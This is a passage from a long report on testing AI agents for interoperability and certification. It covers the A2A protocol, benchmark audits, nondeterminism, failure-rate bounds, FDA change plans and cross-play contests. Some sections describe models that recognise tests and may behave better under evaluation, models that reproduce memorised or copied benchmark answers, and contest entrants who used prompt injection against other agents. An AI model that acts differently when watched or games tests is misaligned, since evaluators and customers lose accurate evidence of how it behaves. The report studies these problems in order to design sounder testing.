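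With three agents, built on the Python, Go and Java SDKs, the route could be Python, Go, Java, Python, Java, Go and back to Python. Those six steps cover every pair in both directions exactly once. Four agents need 12 steps. One bad connection breaks a long chain and hides whatever comes after it, so the kit can also run each connection as a separate test.

The mixture can include different versions of the protocol, and version 1.0 changed the format of almost everything. Ghumare reports that the specification froze on 12 March 2026, but the JavaScript SDK didn't fully support it until 22 July, so products on the old and new versions will have to work together for some time. A client that doesn't state its version counts as using 0.3, and an agent that supports only 1.0 should answer it with a specific error.

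As of May 2026 the kit was far from complete, with finished agents only for released versions of the Python and Go SDKs. The Java team added a test agent in June (A2A Project, 2026). The kit's list of unfinished work included checks that an SDK raises the right errors and rejects updates sent in the wrong order, and that agent cards have the correct structure. Its tests mostly covered conversations in which both sides behave correctly.

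The agents in these chains are also much simpler than the ones people will use. Each SDK's team writes a small program that unpacks the nested instruction and carries it out, without needing a language model to interpret it.

### Do deployed agents comply?

A2A's test kits mainly serve SDK developers. Whether the agents that companies have put online follow the standard is a separate question. In *a2a-compliance*, UltraSkye (2026) writes that A2A's maintainers found real-world compliance to be "near zero", and cites issue 1755 in the protocol's repository. UltraSkye doesn't repeat the number of agents tested or the date, though the claim can't be later than May 2026, when UltraSkye last changed the file. UltraSkye also makes a free tool for checking compliance and uses the claim to explain why people need it. The claim is a reason to measure compliance, but without a sample it doesn't establish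 the rate.

Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for an agent card at each of 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 (about 0.32%) had a card. Lane gives 0.29% of reachable hosts, but that figure divides by all 22,341 hosts, including those that didn't answer. Ten cards passed all his checks, 14 had minor faults and 41 had serious ones.

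Some of the faults look like real mistakes. Twelve cards listed the agent's skills in the wrong form, and one had no name. Fifteen were at an address that A2A abandoned in July 2025, so current clients won't find them.

Other things that Lane counts as faults may be correct. He says he tested the cards against version 1.0, but he marks them down for including a field called "supportedInterfaces". Ghumare's guide shows that version 1.0 introduced this field to replace "url", the single address in older cards, so Lane seems to have tested against at least part of the old format. Eight cards had no "url". If all eight were valid 1.0 cards, the number of valid cards would rise from 10 to 18 out of 65, or 28%. A card that included both fields to suit old and new clients might also have lost marks unfairly. But some of the ten that passed may be valid only under the older version.

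Most public agent cards in this sample probably had errors, but the exact share is uncertain. The sample also leaves out agents that companies use privately. Lane read the cards without giving the agents any tasks, so an agent with a faulty card might still work well. A correct card doesn't guarantee that an agent supports A2A either, since Lane found that some of the ten good cards point to MCP servers instead.

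API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) repeats these figures a month later, but it comes from Lane's own business and isn't a second survey. It does offer a useful explanation for the faulty cards, which is that a company gets no response when it publishes a card and so doesn't learn that the card is wrong. A network operator will soon notice an uncertified phone, but a faulty agent card can sit on a website for a year before another agent tries to read it.

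### An event for several vendors

As of early October 2026, the Linux Foundation, the IETF, the W3C and ETSI don't seem to have published results from a multi-vendor test event for AI agents. The subjects on the W3C agent protocol group's mailing list in May were mostly proposals and meetings. The closest thing to a plugfest comes from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards.

The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026) sets out the rules for an event to which companies bring MCP clients, MCP servers and the login systems that decide which client may use which server. The companies arrange tests with each other remotely, mostly in pairs. One set of tests needs three parties because it checks whether a company's login system can vouch for an employee to another company's server, so the employee doesn't have to log in again.

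After each test, participants fill in a form about their partners. A tick means the partner's feature worked, and a blank means both products claimed to have the feature but it failed. "Unable to test" means the tester's own product lacked it. This label is more informative than ETSI's "not applicable", which doesn't show whose product lacked the feature. If one company ticks a box and its partner leaves the same box blank, the organisers don't accept the forms.

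The published summary makes results look better than the original forms do, because a feature gets a tick if it worked with any partner. In the organisers' worked example, a programming tool fails to log in to an identity service with one of the two methods the tool advertises, but the service's final table still shows a tick because other clients succeed with that method. A customer who owns both products would need to look up the forms, which the foundation also promises to publish, to learn of the failure. The pass mark is also low, since a company needs only one partner and one ticked box in the summary. At an IHE Connectathon, by contrast, a product must succeed with a required number of partners.

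There are no results yet. Participants have until 16 October to complete a first successful test, and the organisers will present the results at a conference between 7 and 9 December. Even if every test succeeds, the results will show only that the right client can reach the right server with the right permissions, not whether the agent then uses those permissions sensibly.

### What "book it" authorised

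Deployed agents also run into problems that the format tests don't address. In a field report published by the Agentic AI Foundation, an engineer writes that independently deployed agents disagree about the structure of data "all the time". The engineer also lost every long request because the client held one connection open until the other agent had finished. Ghumare confirms that waiting is A2A's default, so a client can follow the standard and still time out on a twenty-minute job.

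A disagreement about meaning can be harder to detect than a timeout. Suppose the manager of an architecture firm tells the firm's agent to "sort out a room for twelve on the 14th". The agent contacts a venue company's agent over A2A. The venue's agent finds a non-refundable room for €480, sets the task to "input required" and sends the offer. The firm's agent replies, "Book it."

The firm's agent is asking the venue to hold the room until the manager approves the price. It has always used those words with the firm's travel agency, which never charges before a second confirmation. The venue's agent takes the words as an order. It charges the firm's account, attaches a receipt and marks the task "completed". The next morning the manager moves the meeting to the 21st and discovers that the firm has paid for a room it no longer needs.

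Every protocol test passes. The venue's card is valid and at the right address. Each message has the required fields, and the reply includes the correct task number. The task went from "submitted" to "working" to "input required", back to "working" and then to "completed", a sequence the standard allows. The firm's agent had permission to use the service. If the testers put both SDKs in a chain and pass a nested instruction through it, the instruction will arrive intact.

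The specification doesn't settle who was right. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare explains that A2A gives each of an agent's skills a name, tags and examples but no defined meaning. The venue's card might list "room booking" without indicating whether a booking includes payment. A2A also has a state called "auth required", in which an agent stops to ask for a credential or a person's approval. The venue's agent didn't use it because it thought it already had approval. A2A doesn't cover payment. Companies such as Google Cloud and PayPal are developing separate protocols for it.

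A profile could remove part of the ambiguity. A2A messages can carry structured data as well as text, so the venue industry could agree on a field with two values, "hold" and "purchase", and another for the highest price the customer will pay. A conformance test could then check that the venue's agent never charges for a hold. But the firm's agent was told only to "sort out a room", so it would still have to choose between the two values.

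## Why learned agents are hard to certify with fixed test suites

Suppose the venue companies adopt the field with two values, "hold" and "purchase", and a laboratory wants to certify that one company's booking agent never charges for a hold. If the agent were an ordinary program, the laboratory could send a few hold requests, check that none led to a charge, and issue a certificate. Customers could reasonably expect all later holds to be free too.

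That expectation rests on five assumptions:

- Someone has written down what the product must do.
- The product does the same thing whenever it receives the same input.
- The possible inputs are limited enough for a few tests to represent the rest.
- The product that customers use is the one the laboratory tested.
- The product doesn't behave differently during a test.

Phones and radios don't fully meet these five assumptions, since standards contain ambiguities and makers update their software. Agents built on language models fall much further short of all of them.

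### Writing a requirement that a test can check

Programming should suit written requirements, because a tester can run the finished code. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. In each one, an agent receives a description of a problem in an open-source project, and hidden tests check its fix. Three software engineers reviewed every candidate task before the set appeared in 2024.

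The reviewers who screened SWE-bench Verified still missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description, which is about 16% of the whole set even if all the other tasks are sound. Most of the faulty tests were too strict. For example, one task asks the agent to make a program read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data to expect. The hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function failed.

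OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer test set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that set too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the advice. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Its author had reported the problem to the project and got no reply.

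OpenAI's reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The top-scoring model passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Some of those passes may be good guesses at what the tests required, but others are probably incomplete fixes or remembered answers.

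A request like "Sort out a room for twelve" is much vaguer than a bug report, so a laboratory would do better to certify narrow properties, such as never charging for a hold. It should also check what the agent does rather than how it words its reply. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched exactly. The sequences of tools used were much more alike, averaging 0.87 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones, so the figures may have changed.

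The details the agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, matched less well (0.69). Yagubyan calls this variation benign because it didn't predict failure. That may be true of search terms, but a tester of booking agents would still have to check the date and the price. With those checks, a narrow certificate provides most of what a conformance test does, but only for the property it names, so the customer still doesn't know whether the agent will choose a suitable room.

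### When the same request gets a different answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

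An agent can give different answers to the same request because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it starts with 10²⁰, subtracts 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server that runs a language model changes the order of its sums according to how many requests it is handling at once. An agent might therefore give a different answer on a busy evening because other people are using the same server.

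The researchers made all 1,000 answers identical by fixing the order of the sums, but a set of requests that had taken 26 seconds then took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. A company that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts slower ones, but a company that rents a model depends on what the supplier offers. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic". According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), users can't set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 at all.

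Small differences matter more when an agent takes many steps, because each step builds on the last. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature through SWE-bench Verified ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. One agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0. If the pass mark were 22%, that agent could pass on one run and fail on another.

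A laboratory that tests at temperature 0 may also be testing a different product from the one customers use. One model in the study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

Testers can account for variation between runs by repeating each test and reporting rates. With different supporting software, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% might matter most to a programmer who can check each fix and ask for another, while the 15.5% is more relevant to a customer who can't check the work. Rates describe a variable product accurately, but somebody still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

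### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the venue's agent handles 300 test holds without charging for any of them. It might never make this mistake, or it might make it rarely and have been lucky. If the agent fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

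For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. It therefore takes 300 clean runs to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 30,000 to support the claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. A company that handles 10,000 holds a month could make up to 100 wrongful charges a month at a 1% failure rate, and up to one at a rate of 1 in 10,000. If each run takes a minute and the laboratory does one at a time, 300 runs take five hours and 30,000 take about three weeks.

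A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs. A laboratory that required zero failures would reject many good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, well within the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

Repeated attempts cause the opposite problem. The Wi-Fi Alliance allows unlimited attempts, which is reasonable for a radio that will probably keep failing until an engineer fixes it. But an agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of a clean record on each attempt. If its developer can try ten times, the chance of at least one clean record is about 40%, with no improvement to the agent. A laboratory should therefore count every attempt.

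The runs must also be independent. If a tester writes 30 different requests and sends each one ten times, the agent completes 300 runs, but its failures may depend mostly on the request. In that case the tester has a sample of 30, and a clean record only supports a failure rate below about 10%. (Pairs of agents need larger samples still.)

### Requests worded in new ways

The 3/n bound applies only to requests drawn from the same mixture as the tests. This is easy to arrange for a simple protocol. The flow-control field in the ATM example has four bits, so a laboratory can try all 16 values. But a customer can ask for a hold by writing "pencil us in", "keep it for us until Friday" or "book it, but check with me before you pay", and nobody can list every possible wording. Ambiguous requests also make agents less consistent. In Yagubyan's tests, the agreement between the details agents passed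 to tools was 0.72 for clear requests and 0.52 for ambiguous ones.

Suppose the venue's agent wrongly charges a fifth of the customers who write "pencil us in" and makes no other mistakes. If 1% of the test requests use that phrase, the agent's failure rate in the laboratory is 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If it passes, the laboratory correctly reports a failure rate below 1%. Then a chain of wedding venues adopts the agent, and half of its customers write "pencil us in". The failure rate is now 10%, ten times the reported limit, although the agent hasn't changed.

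More tests with the old mixture would probably reveal the fault, but they would still give the wrong rate for the wedding venues. The error can be worse if someone wants the agent to fail. A dishonest customer who finds a sentence that gets a free room will use it every time, however rare it was in the tests.

A laboratory can at least state on the certificate which kinds of requests it used, so the wedding chain knows to run its own tests. The venue company can also take some decisions away from the model. If the message contains the value "hold", an ordinary program between the agent and the payment system can refuse the charge, whatever the model decides. The laboratory can certify that program with a fixed test suite. Such a program is probably the best protection for rules that are simple enough to code, but it doesn't help when the customer's own agent picks the wrong value.

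### Changes after the test

The venue's agent consists of a model, a prompt with the company's instructions, and tools such as the payment system. The company might rewrite the prompt to make the agent friendlier, or the supplier might update the model. Either change could affect how the agent treats a hold.

The company can pin versions, which means using only the model, prompt and tools that the laboratory tested. The laboratory then has to record them precisely. According to DCOD, a French-language technology site, draft guidelines from the American standards institute NIST call for evaluators to document settings such as the temperature and how much reasoning the model may do. With pinning, the certificate again covers the product in use, but only while the supplier keeps the old model available. Pinning also preserves the old version's faults, as browser makers found with SQLite.

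A company that updates a certified agent may have to retest it after each change, as makers of phones and radios often do. Rerunning only the tests that a change seems to affect, as Bluetooth sometimes allows, is riskier with a language model, because adding a sentence to the prompt about being friendly might also make the agent more likely to complete bookings. A full retest restores the evidence but takes as many runs as the original test. If the company updates the agent every week and wants to keep claiming a failure rate below 1%, it needs at least 15,600 runs a year.

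Medical device regulators already have a procedure for learned products that change. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective.

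FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them (including the pass marks), and assesses the benefits and risks. FDA (2025) kept these parts when it reissued the guidance.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for cancer in photographs of skin, and plans to retrain it each year on new photographs. Its plan might require each new version to find at least as many cancers as the old one, without more false alarms, in photographs that were not used to train it. The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, such as other hospitals. If the new version meets these requirements, the company can release it. If the company releases a version that fails one,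 the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it.

The main strength of this system is that the company commits to a pass mark before it sees the results. A certificate for the venue's agent could similarly allow the company to replace the model if the new version handles 3,000 new hold requests without making a charge, which would support a failure rate below 0.1%.

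However, the system suits narrow products better than general agents. The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, and the device must keep its intended use. A company that rents its model doesn't know what the supplier will change next, so it can't describe those changes in a plan. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises an August discussion paper in which the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models. The options range from keeping internal records to getting the FDA's authorisation before each change. The discussion paper proposes no change in policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), and comments are open until 19 October.

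Experience with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) is also limited. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices did not use them between 2023 and 2025, though some may not have intended to change their products much.

### Tests that an agent knows or recognises

Even if a phone maker reads the whole test suite in advance, the phone still has to send the right messages to pass. But a language model whose training data includes a test may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar problem.

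In the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about the tasks. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some of them. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of both the description and the fix, including the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. Answers can also leak during a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

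While working on the task with the missing setting, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A model that can recognise a test could behave better during it than in real use. For example, if an agent recognised 90% of its tests and made no errors in those, but wrongly charged for 5% of holds the rest of the time, the laboratory would measure a failure rate of 0.5%, while customers would see 5%. Running more of the same tests would make the laboratory more confident in the 0.5% figure without bringing it closer to the real rate.

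Fresh tests solve part of this problem. A laboratory could generate new names, dates, prices and wordings for each session, so that remembered answers don't help. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately, but admits that these take a lot of resources. According to DCOD, the NIST draft suggests putting unique strings in test files so that testers can check whether a model has seen them. The draft also asks evaluators to publish full transcripts, which helps other researchers find mistakes but exposes the questions to later models. A laboratory that publishes its transcripts should therefore stop using those tests.

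New tests introduce new faults, and checking the tests takes a lot of work. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task in SWE-bench Pro. Results also become harder to compare, since agents that passed in March and June took different tests. A model may still recognise that a booking is artificial even if nobody has used it before. Fresh tests therefore restore protection against remembered answers, but only partly restore protection against agents that recognise a test.

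### Monitoring agents in use

Monitoring avoids several of these problems because it covers the current version of the agent and real customer requests. The venue company could run a program that compares every charge with the value in the customer's message and reports any charge for a hold. With 10,000 holds a week and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the program would find about one wrongful charge a week. The rate would rise quickly after a bad update, or when a wedding chain with different habits joined.

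Monitoring finds a fault only after it has harmed a customer, and only if the records show it. The program would detect a charge for a hold, but not a case where the customer wanted a hold and the customer's agent sent "purchase". The laboratory can rely on monitoring for much of its evidence when a refund would correct the mistake, but it needs far stronger evidence before an agent places its first order for a hospital's medicines.

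## How cross-play testing between developers' agents would work

The direct way to find out how the venue's booking agent will work with another company's agent is to connect the two and give them a task. A laboratory can send the booking agent thousands of requests and still not know this. Researchers have paired game-playing programs in this way for years, and they have a simple way to score the results.

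### Measuring the gap

In a hypothetical example, developers A, B and C each make a purchasing agent for restaurants and a sales agent for wholesalers. A tester connects every purchasing agent to every sales agent and records the percentage of orders each pair completes correctly.

| | A sells | B sells | C sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buys | 94 | 88 | 62 |
| B buys | 86 | 92 | 66 |
| C buys | 70 | 72 | 90 |

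J(A,B) is the average score when A's and B's agents work together. Either developer can supply the buyer, so J(A,B) is the mean of two cells, (88 + 86)/2 = 87. Similarly, J(A,C) is 66 and J(B,C) is 69. The diagonal cells are the self-play scores.

The cross-play gap is the mean self-play score minus the mean score over unlike pairs:

gap = (94 + 92 + 90)/3 − (87 + 66 + 69)/3 = 92 − 74 = 18 points

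Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* and interpret a large gap as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their training.

Most of the gap here comes from C's agents. Without them, it would be 6 points (93 − 87). C's agents aren't necessarily at fault, since A and B may share an unwritten habit about confirming orders. But C's agents do worse as sellers than as buyers when they deal with other companies, so C's engineers would probably look at the sales agent first.

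### Other-Play and what came after

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "cross-play" and explains the problem with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers. They score only if they pick the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one of the nine because they are worth more. Another developer's agent will do the same, but the two will pick the same lever only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one that strangers can tell apart from the rest, so both agents could choose it and score 0.9 every time.

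Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to choose the tenth lever. It repeatedly shuffles labels that don't affect the game, separately for each player, so that a private code based on those labels stops working.

The researchers tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. A perfect score is 25. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, then had every pair of agents trained with the same method play 10,000 games together.

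| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| Standard with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

A developer who looked only at the self-play scores could not have told these methods apart. The standard agents had invented private codes. In one pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play also seemed to help with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with one trained by ordinary self-play.

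A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is not useful if both scores are low. Hu and colleagues tried another method whose agents scored 1.04 with themselves and 1.06 with each other. One bad agent can also distort the average. Removing the worst of the twelve agents in the table's third row raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 21.09. Testers should therefore publish the cross-play score beside the gap, and give each developer its own row and column of the matrix.

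The gap also misses any loss that occurs in both self-play and cross-play. *CooperBench* (2026) gives two coding agents related jobs, and four of the five models did significantly worse as a pair than a single agent did alone. An event should include a single-agent baseline wherever one agent could do the whole task.

All the partners in the Hanabi experiment came from one laboratory. To check whether that matters, Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 versions of an Other-Play training program, with different network designs and settings. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played badly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This is encouraging for developers who want a simple way to estimate cross-play before testing with other developers' agents. But the study covers one game and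 one training method, and commercial developers haven't agreed on a training method.

Language models might need less cross-play testing because they have all learned from human writing. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence for this. xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 at Hanabi when playing with its own copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3 with its own. When one copy of Grok 3 Mini joined teams of o4-mini, the mixed teams scored between the two averages, with no sign of the collapse seen in the older trained agents.

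*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from a simpler game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or leave it off, then her partner Bob guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between Bob and the animal, which guarantees a net score of 5. She should use the light if she and Bob have agreed on a code, and remove the wall if they are strangers.

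In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then used "on" for the cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant the dog. Mixed pairs averaged well below the 5 points guaranteed by the safe option. Newer models aren't reliably better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

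The two results are compatible because language models playing Hanabi can fall back on what a hint literally says, whereas a light has no literal meaning. The phrase "Book it" is somewhere between the two.

### Contests that mix independent agents

RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, has run a contest among independently built agents since 2013. In its drop-in player competition, the organisers form football teams from robots that different groups have programmed. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) covers the first three years, with 56 entries from 30 organisations and 38 games. All the robots were the same model, so only the software differed. The contest was optional in 2013, and six teams entered. The league made it compulsory the next year, and 25 teams took part.

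The organisers announced each line-up between thirty minutes and a few hours before the match, to keep teams from agreeing on tactics. The robots sent each other messages in a standard format. In 2014 nobody checked the format, and several teams probably sent messages that only their usual teammates could understand. In 2015 a program stopped each robot from playing until its messages had the required fields. This check was a small conformance test before the interoperability test, and an agent event should have one too.

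A robot can pass that check and still be a poor partner. In the RoboCup Standard Platform League's *2016 Drop-in Player Strategies*, one team wrote that its robot sent correct messages about itself but ignored all messages from other robots.

A team's ranking in the main competition, where all of its robots run the same group's software, was a weak guide to its ranking in the drop-in contest, where robots play with unfamiliar teammates. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.73 among the six teams of 2013, but only 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015. UNSW Australia won the main competition in 2014 and 2015 but came ninth in the drop-in contest both years.

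Scoring was difficult because a strong robot can win without cooperating. In the 2023 contest for adult-size robots, one group's robots scored all 26 goals in four drop-in games that ended 26–0 in total, according to *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024). In earlier contests, human judges marked teamwork separately, and their marks were then combined with the goals. In 2014 one robot missed most of its games and got a mark so low that, after rescaling, most of the other marks bunched near the top, so the judges' opinions counted for less than the organisers had intended. Keeping the teamwork marks separate from the goals would have avoided this.

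The International AI Negotiations Competition recruited 253 people to write prompts for language-model agents that bargained over furniture, a lease or a job offer. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 120,000 negotiations, in which every agent met every other. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals but got less out of each one. Some entrants also succeeded with prompt injection, which means writing text that the other agent mistakes for its own instructions.

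The organisers calculated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were enough to identify a consistent winner. They chose 200, or about one per opponent. That is enough to rank agents but far too few to measure how often a particular pair fails.

The Concordia Contest of 2024 tested cooperation among agents whose interests only partly agree, such as merchants who haggle over fruit or villages that need an alliance against raiders. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries from 25 teams. In "resident" scenarios, the entrant's agent controlled most of the characters and the organisers' agents controlled a few. In "visitor" scenarios, the organisers' agents controlled most of them, so the entrant's agent had to fit in with an unfamiliar majority. The best entrants then played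 each other.

The organisers held back 14 scenarios for the final assessment. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the public scenarios, which suggests they had tuned them to those scenarios.

Whether these contests truly crossed developers depends on which part of the agent each entrant built.

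| Contest or experiment | What differed between partners | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCup drop-in | All the software | The robot and the message format |
| AI Negotiations Competition | The prompt | One model, GPT-4o-mini |
| Concordia Contest | The code around the model | One model, Gemma 2 9B |
| *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* | The model | The researchers' prompts |
| Hayler and colleagues | The model | The researchers' prompts |

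Only RoboCup fully tested cross-play between developers. The two language model contests used one model, which kept costs down and stopped richer teams from buying an advantage. None of these studies paired complete commercial agents, each with its developer's own model, prompts and tools.

### A pre-release event

An event for commercial agents could take most of its rules from these contests and from plugfests. The design proposed below uses the flour order as its example.

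Each developer would enter a purchasing agent and a sales agent, and record the exact model, prompt and tools each one uses. Once the agents' messages were confirmed to follow the protocol, every purchasing agent would be paired with every sales agent. The organisers wouldn't reveal the pairings until the last moment, and wouldn't tell an agent which developer had built the agent it was dealing with.

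The organisers would publish the types of scenario in advance, such as an order with a deadline or a cancelled booking. They would keep the scored variants hidden and write new ones each time. Some variants would add a complication, such as a van breaking down.

A simulated user would give each agent its instructions. The restaurant's manager, for instance, would be a program with a private list of facts: she needs 40 kilos of flour by noon on Thursday, could manage with 35 and won't pay more than €60. She would reveal these facts only if the agent asked. If the program ran on one entrant's model, that entrant's agents might understand her better than other agents would, so the organisers should rotate the models that play the users.

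The agents would work on dummy systems with realistic permissions. The purchasing agent could spend up to €60 from a test account and read the stock database, but not alter it. The organisers would also need to log every message, tool call and refused action. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, keeps similar records of who owns each item, its condition and what the agents have promised, so researchers can link each of six types of safety failure to the transactions it affected.

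Testers would judge separately whether each run completed its task and whether it harmed anyone. They would check completion using the dummy warehouse's records, not the agents' claims. If the sales agent finds forty kilos of flour for the restaurant by cancelling a bakery's order, the task succeeds, but the run should still fail on harm. A combined score could hide that failure, as RoboCup's combined score hid the judges' marks.

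After a failure, the two developers would receive a private report with the messages and the point where the agents' actions stopped matching. For example, if the agents interpreted "Thursday works" differently, the report would show that one closed the task while the other was still waiting for a confirmation. Either developer could then change its agent and ask for a retest.

The retest should use new variants and all the partners, because a change that helps with one partner can cause problems with another. It would also help identify false alarms, since a few of the hundreds of combinations of agent pair and scenario will look bad by chance.

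Fixing some faults would require a shared rule. Hayler and colleagues gave all their agents the same short document of general principles for working with strangers, and every pair then chose the safe option and scored 5. Such a document works much like a profile, and it depends on both agents having it. If Bob had read it but Alice had not, and she used the light anyway, he would decline to guess and the pair would score half a point. An event that found the same misunderstanding in many pairs should therefore report it to the group responsible for the protocol, as ETSI does after a Plugtest.

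### The size of the event

If six developers' agents each played both roles, there would be 36 pairings, six of them self-play. Running each pairing 300 times in each of 20 scenarios would take 36 × 20 × 300 = 216,000 episodes. These numbers are illustrative, but 300 is useful because, by the 3/n bound, that many runs without a failure would support a failure rate below 1% for that pairing in that scenario.

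If an episode took five minutes and the organisers ran 500 at a time, they would finish in 36 hours. At an assumed 50 cents per episode, the models would cost $108,000, a small expense for six companies about to release commercial agents. The negotiation competition ran more than half as many episodes, though with a small, cheap model. Academic researchers can't always afford even a modest number of runs. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) ran open models 20 times at each level of difficulty but closed ones only 10 times, because of the fees.

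The matrix grows with the square of the number of developers, so twelve developers would need 864,000 episodes. Testing in two stages would reduce that number. A first pass with 30 runs per scenario takes 21,600 episodes for six developers. It has a 79% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 5% of runs, but only a 26% chance if the fault occurs in 1%. The organisers could then do the full 300 runs only for combinations that failed in the first pass and for scenarios where a mistake would be serious.

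### Effects that need more than two agents

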